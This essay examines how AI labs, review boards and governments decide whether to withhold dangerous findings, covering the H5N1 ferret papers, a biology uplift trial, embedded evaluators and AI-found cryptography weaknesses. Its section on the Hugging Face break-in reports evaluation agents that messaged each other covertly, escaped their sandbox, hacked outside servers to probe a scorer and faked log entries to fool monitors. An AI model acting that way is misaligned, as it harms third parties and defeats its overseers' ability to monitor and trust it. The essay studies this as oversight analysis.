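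Shevlane and Dafoe also say a group should not discount the danger of publishing because another group will publish soon, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Under its policy, DeepSeek does the opposite when it measures a new model against what others have already released. If ten laboratories are each about to finish a similar model and all expect the others to publish, they may all publish even if every one of them would have preferred to wait. But a laboratory that waits while the others ignore it gives up the benefits of publishing and protects nobody. It therefore makes sense for a laboratory to take into account competitors that will publish regardless, but not those waiting to see what it does.

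### Who gains from a short lag and who from a long one

How much time defenders need before others reach the same result depends on what they have to do. Four months is plenty of time to patch software but far too little to get people to stop trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Publishing by default makes the most sense when others will reach the same result well before defenders can prepare, because withholding then deprives users of some benefit and protects hardly anyone. It makes the least sense when others are years away from the result, because attackers then get it years earlier than they otherwise would.

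The developer with the best model can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation on its own if its competitors are two years behind, although its mistakes also matter more in that case. If its competitors are four months behind, holding back gives it time to warn software companies and do little else. A developer in fifth place changes almost nothing by holding back, whatever the lag, unless it is the one that would have published the weights.

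Conferences can do little to keep a finished result secret, since authors post preprints. They can influence what other researchers do when they reach the same result, most of all when only a handful of groups can reach it and those groups know one another. But many research groups were able to reproduce GPT-2, and the Brown students released their copy without consulting OpenAI's policy team.

A review board is useful even if some groups stay outside it. Suppose a three-member board that decides by majority covers nine of the ten groups in the earlier example, and the tenth decides for itself. The chance of a wrong release is then 12.5%, compared with 65% with no board. With five groups outside the board, it is 43%. The board also has to rule within the lag, because a ruling that takes four months hardly matters if others will match the model in that time.

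A government can bind every developer in its territory with one decision. This is a strong argument for a government veto when only a few domestic companies can build a dangerous model and everyone else is years behind. The argument is much weaker when the lag is short, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come almost entirely from China, according to @IT, and a US veto doesn't apply there. In that case, a government may do more good by testing closed models early and using the months before an open model catches up to get hospitals, banks and power companies to patch their systems.

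The lag can change, however, because it depends on what the companies that publish the strongest open models decide. DeepSeek now says it won't publish weights that match the best closed models in a dangerous skill unless it finds a margin of safety. If the other leading open-weight developers did the same, the lag in those skills would grow and withholding would work better for everyone else. If even one of them refused, the lag would shrink again.

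## Who can judge the danger, and who can be trusted to

Withholding a result helps only if the result is dangerous, so someone has to judge how dangerous it is. The people who know the most about it usually have the most to gain from that judgment.

People who would leave the decision to researchers or companies mostly fear that anyone else would know too little, and so would block harmless work and miss dangers hidden in technical details. People who want a board or a government to decide mostly fear that researchers and companies have an interest in the outcome. Evidence supports both fears. Two NeurIPS committees that read the same papers flagged mostly different ones, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause.

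### A board that changed its mind about bird flu

Biologists argued publicly about this more than a decade ago. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it passed between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom spreads from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a similar result. The US government had funded both teams, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

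Reviewers had initially approved both projects as fitting the official research agendas for flu, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The journals' editors now asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, to review the papers. Its 25 voting seats cover fields from microbiology to law enforcement. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of possible misuse.

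In December 2011 the board recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought the security risk outweighed benefits such as new vaccines or better monitoring of birds for dangerous mutations, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Fouchier had added to the alarm by calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. In January he, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes.

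The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody had a system for doing so. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a group of experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the group preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. The US government then asked the board to reconsider.

At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts, heard from the authors and received a classified briefing. Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Ferrets had died only after researchers put a large dose directly into their windpipes. Many outsiders had thought his virus was deadly when it spread through the air. Members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains. This time they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's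 paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further changes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

Supporters of leaving decisions to insiders can point to the ferret case. The board had recommended restrictions on a virus that sounded worse than it was, and the scientist who had made the virus corrected the board. But he also wanted to publish, and the board had no laboratory of its own to check what he said. Michael Osterholm, one of the six members who voted against publishing, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that the meeting's organisers had tilted it towards publication. He also objected that the outside experts who briefed the board did the same kind of work and had a stake in the ruling. The board needed flu specialists to understand the papers, but most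 flu specialists had an interest in how it ruled.

Six of the eighteen voters heard the same new evidence and still disagreed. Knowing how ferrets die doesn't show how likely a terrorist is to copy the experiment, or how much of that risk is worth taking for a better vaccine. A paper's author has no special knowledge of either. A board could therefore rely on authors and rival specialists for the facts, and let members whose careers don't depend on the result weigh the risks. Two years after the second vote, the retired judge Ehrlich found in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

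### What a laboratory trial could measure

Nobody could run an experiment to find out whether publishing the flu papers would lead to an attack. AI developers, however, can measure part of the danger they worry about. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice, which researchers can test with novices in a laboratory.

Most evidence on whether a model could guide a beginner through dangerous work has been indirect. Many people have forecast that it could, because leading models outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge, of designing laboratory procedures and of working out why an experiment failed. But the beginner also has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out delicate steps by hand for weeks. Earlier studies in physical laboratories had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

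Hong and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before learning which participants had used the models, and had independent judges decide who had succeeded.

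Of the roughly 76 people in each group, four with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Results from written tests would have led most people to expect a clear advantage for the group with models, but none appeared.

The numbers are too small to rule out a benefit, however. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it. The group with models also did better on four of the five separate tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells in dishes), 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their range of plausible values included no benefit.

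The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Every such trial will have this problem, because recruiting people, training them in laboratory safety, running the experiment and analysing the results takes months, and a developer wants to decide about a launch in weeks. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training in biology, who may get more out of a model than a novice does. So someone still has to forecast how much further a new model would move the result.

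The trial still helps anyone deciding whom to trust. Researchers, whoever employs them, have few ways to steer a result if they fix the analysis in advance and let strangers judge the outcomes. If a company ran its own trials under the same rules, readers would have to take less on its word, though they would still have to trust its choice of tasks and participants.

### Two accounts of one break-in

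On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, and two outside groups published theirs. Insiders and outsiders rarely investigate the same event and publish their findings on the same day. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

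OpenAI had been measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) ran on an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but all could install software through a shared service called Artifactory. The agents left one another messages through this service and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers.

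OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing facts. Its agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory since May, and an internal team noticed late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service to communicate and to probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and took it down, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later with some repairs. It detected the trouble again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. The outside investigators could not have reported most of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's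 own response.

The investigators gave a much fuller account of what the agents did. By their count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They also questioned the accepted motive. Fortune (2026) had described the agents in July as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also described them as looking for solutions online. But the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. The investigators found reasoning in the agents' records about a scorer that would check whether the agents had used the intended flaw, a check OpenAI had never implemented. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

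The remedy depends on the agents' motive. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by guarding the answers, but if agents try to fool the scorer, the developer also has reason to doubt its test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post from the same day, does describe how the agents tried to satisfy the imagined check. OpenAI's account drew partly on the outside investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

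METR and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether agents succeeded in faking records of their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples it found were small tests of the technique. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have meant different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. Neither side could clear this up in its report, because the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's before publication. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring what agents do and the reasoning they write down, so the accuracy of those records matters a great deal.

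### What the outside investigators needed

A month before the reports appeared, METR described what an independent investigator of such an incident would need. The Decoder lists the main items, and the investigators at OpenAI had some of them.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Freedom to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
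| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' written reasoning, though most lacked a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed questions |

An outsider's conclusions depend heavily on what the insider hands over. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a further set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. The investigators wrote that they understood the incident much better after each return and revised their report substantially. They would have had no way to make OpenAI provide more than the first set.

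OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions and could remove any non-public information. It limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty snippets, although the investigators had used more than a hundred in their private report. They reported that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they said so.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

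While drafting, they also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who needs a company's invitation faces this pressure even without taking its money.

Limits on an investigation's scope can hide more than redactions do. The outside report on Hugging Face could not have told readers whether the incident was isolated or one of many, because the investigators had no mandate to ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI may dispute the count.

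### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company doesn't have to wait for an accident and an invitation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The two companies have taken different approaches.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. It also noted that some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Faculty may know a great deal about testing models, but its parent company has a reason to keep Anthropic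 happy.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered.

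Anthropic gives most other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing on the subject where an outside check may matter most.

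Anthropic justifies embedding METR's staff by comparing them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiner has to work inside it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner and can't dismiss one, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it.

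OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November, describes the work of its four outside assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them, as the team explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is assessing alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

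This falls short of the access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi thought the four organisations were good choices, but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's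 stronger promise.

The limit on conversations may be the most damaging of these. In the Hugging Face case, one team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. An assessor who could talk to anyone might have heard about it from that team, but a list of approved contacts might not have included anyone who knew.

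Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up or to engage with outsiders. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make its assessors less useful. The company could reduce the fear by publishing what staff may tell assessors without asking first.

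None of these evaluators can stop a release, but they can tell the public when a company has released a model despite what its own tests found, which outsiders previously had little way of learning. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, an assessor who had seen the test results could have confirmed the company's reason, or warned the public if it had launched the model anyway. That works only if the assessor's remit covers the model and the assessor can publish before the launch.

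Another constraint is that very few organisations have people who can do this work. METR helped to investigate OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, is investigating break-ins by Anthropic's models, and now has staff embedded at both companies. Anthropic keeps its six evaluators separate even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. Someone who has worked inside several laboratories is better placed to spot what one of them has missed, but an organisation that depends on invitations from all of them has more to lose by offending any one.

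## What the public should be told when a result is withheld

Outside evaluators can warn the public about a company's research only if they are allowed to describe what they saw, but sometimes the description would help an attacker. AI companies and US officials faced this problem in late 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

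The lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November have no practical effect on today's systems, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed are in cryptography that people now use. The public heard about both within a few days, and some people mistook them for a single discovery.

### An easy case in July

Anthropic had already handled a simpler disclosure that summer, about a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Digital signatures prove that a message comes from its claimed sender. A team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a standard and had moved it into a third round of review in May.

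Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the cryptographic scheme HAWK that makes secret keys easier to recover. Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by the number of operations the best attack needs. For a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, the estimate fell from 2^64 to 2^38, or 67 million times fewer, and Anthropic's program could find a key in under four hours on one server. For the smallest version meant for real use, it fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far beyond any computer. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reported that the model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and that the researcher directing it did not specialise in this kind of cryptography.

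Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. On 28 July it published the paper and posted a notice on NIST's forum. The code it released attacks only the practice version. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, as Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026) reported. Doubling its parameters would have repaired the scheme but made it too slow or bulky to compete.

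The wait of a month or two did very little harm because nobody used HAWK yet. Delay can also have causes other than secrecy. Xakep's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's observation that Anthropic's staff needed almost a month to understand the model's method and confirm that it was correct.

### Two weeks of silence about lattices

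On 16 November Anthropic sent draft papers on lattices to several outside cryptographers. It also gave drafts to the US government. The main paper describes a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace today's cryptography before quantum computers can break it.

The attack beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The speed-up grows with the size of each building block in a scheme, whereas the NIST standards become stronger by using more blocks of the same size. The reviewers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the standards. But on 16 November no outsider had checked this, and a headline about broken post-quantum encryption could have stopped organisations from upgrading, so Anthropic had a good reason to want a review before it published.

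It also kept the review secret, but the secret leaked in pieces. Speculation had been building since October, when the payments consultant Birch (2026) noted in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was missing from a long list of mathematics papers OpenAI had released. The blogger thezvi compiled a timeline of what followed. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. By 28 November, the Guardian was reporting the rumours, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had published a post to reassure its customers. One rumour was that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods.

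On Sunday 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block, and many readers took it as a sign that Anthropic would soon announce something. Weis replied that CIRG was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything. The site listed 21 cryptographers from universities and companies, serving in a personal capacity, and a statement marked "Forthcoming". *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) pointed out that the site did not explain how the group would choose its cases or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment.

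The same day, Charles Hoskinson, founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper. He posted its title as a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a text. The text can't be computed from the hash, but anyone who guesses the text can check the guess by hashing it. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title to prevent this, and by the next morning someone had worked it out.

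Anthropic published the papers that evening, and CIRG published its assessment with them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advised people to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. CIRG also expected others to improve the attack soon.

The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the two weeks of secrecy a failed attempt at responsible disclosure that had caused needless panic. Thezvi replied that critics were blaming Anthropic for how other people had covered the story. Glazer is at least partly right, because Anthropic's silence helped the rumours spread. The review was worth having, since people could read an independent verdict alongside the paper. But Anthropic could have announced on 28 November that it would publish a lattice result in two days, with an outside assessment, without revealing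 anything an attacker could use.

### A warning about something else

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting encryption now in use. In a separate statement with the White House's cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, it said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that the agencies did not name the affected systems.

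They said more about what to do. The NSA told operators to list where they use the older algorithms and to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* and The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Buyers for national security systems already had to choose quantum-resistant products from 1 January.

A few hours later Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, knew more than the public. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reported that he said the researchers had given industry time to act before any technique became public.

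On Monday Anthropic described a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind the new standards, and on Wednesday the government urged everyone to adopt those standards because of a weakness it would not name. Anyone who thought the two weaknesses were the same could conclude that the government was recommending a broken system. Before the lattice papers came out, the investor Nic Carter had predicted that cryptocurrency projects would drop lattice-based signatures. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

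In a joint statement posted on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. System owners needed that information on 2 December, and it does not help attackers with the method.

| Finding | Who decided what to publish | Who knew early | Who had to wait | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
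| HAWK | Anthropic | HAWK's designers | Other cryptographers and the public | One to two months |
| Lattice results | Anthropic | Several outside cryptographers and the US government | Other cryptographers, and anyone adopting the new standards | Two weeks |
| Undisclosed weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, in close consultation with the US government | The government, then some companies, including Cloudflare | Most system owners and the public | Unknown, and the methods are still secret |

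The companies wrote that they had reported the undisclosed weaknesses "promptly", which outsiders cannot check without the dates. Their statement does not mention consulting other governments or independent cryptographers. CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

### What the market reaction can and can't show

On 3 December bitcoin fell by as much as 14%, to below $50,800, its lowest price in two years. Over 12 hours the fall wiped out more than $2.77 billion of bets that cryptocurrency prices would rise. Shares in Coinbase lost 10%. These figures are from *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, which blamed the fall on the combination of urgent warnings and little detail.

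Other things were pushing the price down too. Bitcoin had already fallen about 24% in November, and at the end of October thieves had taken some $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. Many traders had borrowed to buy, so a modest fall forced them to sell, which pushed the price down further. Khaleej Times' *Bitcoin plunges 14% as quantum security fears shake crypto* (2026) quotes analysts who thought security fears alone could not explain the drop.

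Bitcoin depends on digital signatures that its users will have to replace, so a complete and accurate warning would probably have lowered its price too. Of the fall that the warning caused, only the extra part that came from people imagining something worse than the truth counts against withholding, and nobody can measure that part while the truth is secret.

The episode shows that early knowledge of such findings is worth a lot of money. A company that shares a draft should keep a list of everyone who has seen it and ask them not to trade on it before publication. It could publish the list afterwards.

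### Naming the algorithm and the size of the effect

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the communications on the evening of 2 December. He said the public should at least be told which algorithms are affected and by how much.

The size of a weakness matters because it determines how quickly users need to act. Suppose the best attack on a scheme needs 2^128 operations. If a discovery cuts that a thousandfold, the attack still needs about 2^118, and users can replace the scheme at their next upgrade. If a discovery cuts it to 2^64, a well-equipped attacker could recover keys, and users should replace the scheme this month. Both discoveries would count as "weaknesses". The agencies' phrase, that there is no immediate and widespread threat, rules out the worst case, but a reader can't tell from it whether a rich state could attack a few chosen targets, or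 whether everyone could be at risk in three years.

Knowing the algorithm would also help an organisation with thousands of systems decide which to upgrade first. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince gave some guidance, telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments. His advice was precautionary and doesn't identify the weakness, but it does make Buterin's request look less risky, because naming the algorithm would narrow attackers' search less if they already have a short list of candidates.

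The argument against Buterin is that researchers elsewhere would know where to look and, given the size, would know when they had found it. Two companies had found such weaknesses separately, so a third group probably could too, and the statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". Every extra detail might bring that discovery forward, and the months lost would matter to those who are still upgrading.

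Naming the affected family of algorithms seems worth the risk, since defenders learn what to fix first and attackers learn little beyond what Prince had said. Giving an exact size is harder to justify. The companies could instead have asked independent cryptographers to read the results in confidence and publish a rough grade, such as whether an attack would take a criminal gang's budget or a state's. CIRG had done something similar for the lattice papers days earlier, but Anthropic picked who received those drafts, so CIRG would need to choose the readers itself.

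The companies' own behaviour is some evidence too. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, so it is more convincing than a description of how serious the result is. Such behaviour can also hint at what was withheld. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. People will read these announcements as clues to the undisclosed weaknesses, but organisations had been planning to replace such standards for years because of quantum computers, so the announcements don't show what the weaknesses are.

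### Slower disclosure or slower research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, defended the companies' testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepted caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to fix those systems, but objected to slowing the discoveries themselves, arguing that adversaries would make them anyway. According to the article, Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

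Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, but her argument only partly supports them. She credits the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and independent review. People trust a scheme because many outsiders have tried to break it and published their results. If companies withhold the most powerful attacks indefinitely, that review continues only inside the companies.

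They have also made it harder for outsiders to do the same work. Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes sense as a defence against criminals, but it also hinders professors who study such attacks, because they ask the models the same questions.

### The NSA's earlier review of papers

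American cryptographers have dealt with a similar arrangement. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish work on strong ciphers, which worried the NSA, an agency that protects American communications and reads foreign ones. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask authors to change a paper or not publish it, and they could refuse.

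One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed even a voluntary scheme. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for a cipher device, then lifted it after protests.

Such a scheme fails if someone leaks the paper, as happened in 1989. That year Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

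Like that scheme, the 2026 consultation is voluntary, but companies are under more pressure. A professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA's request and lose little, whereas Anthropic had seen its newest model go offline in June because of a government letter. The NSA still has two jobs that can conflict, since a weakness in cryptography that foreigners use is valuable to it as long as they keep using it. In December it urged people to replace the older cryptography, as an agency that put defence first would do. However, outsiders can't see which details officials asked the companies to leave out. The government could publish how many findings it has reviewed, and how often it asked for a delay or a cut, without describing any of them.

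### Proving a result without publishing it

Google tried a technical solution in March 2026. It announced that a quantum computer could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units it calculates with. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. The record that summer was just under 100 logical qubits, so the threat was still some way off, but closer than people had believed.

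Google withheld the algorithm but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had it. Such a proof convinces someone that you know something without revealing what you know. In the basic version, the doubter repeatedly asks random questions that only someone with the knowledge can reliably answer, and the answers reveal nothing else. If a bluffer has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of answering 20 in a row is less than one in a million. In practice, software handles the exchange.

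Google's attempt to prove its result while keeping the algorithm secret went badly, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that Google's proof system would also accept false claims. They used it to "prove" that a quantum computer could break the encryption without a type of logical operation that it needs to do so. Google corrected the flaw in mid-April, but by then the algorithm was already out, having stayed secret for only a few days.

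The flaw was fixable, but secrecy that lasts a few days is hardly worth the trouble. Once other researchers heard exactly how small the machine could be, they knew that a much better algorithm existed and had a number to aim for. To prove that they had found a serious weakness, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to state the algorithm and the resources needed to attack it, which they chose to withhold.

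A proof of this kind also supports only part of what the public wants to know. Google could prove that an attack is possible with a given amount of computing resources because it had found one, but nobody can prove in the same way that no attack would work with less. Any assurance that a weakness poses no immediate threat therefore depends on the judgement of people who have tried to find a better attack and failed.

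A simpler tool would establish the dates. On the day of a discovery, a company can compute a hash of its write-up, mixing in random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and leave it with an outside body. When the company publishes, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the write-up existed on that day. If both companies had done this, the outside body could later have confirmed how promptly they told the government, without needing to see any equations.

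### Attacks that failed

Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan professor and CIRG member, had asked AI companies on 20 November to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's summary of his article. Most people had not yet heard of the lattice papers. CIRG later expanded on the second request, asking companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

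A failed attack is useful because trust in a cipher comes from the attempts it has survived. In July Mythos Preview had also sped up an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data and web traffic, by 200 to 800 times. The weakened version used seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even against that the attack remained far from practical. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thought it was perhaps more significant that the model had found no stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher. If companies publish only their successes, the public will hear only about the schemes that got weaker and never learn which ones withstood the same effort.

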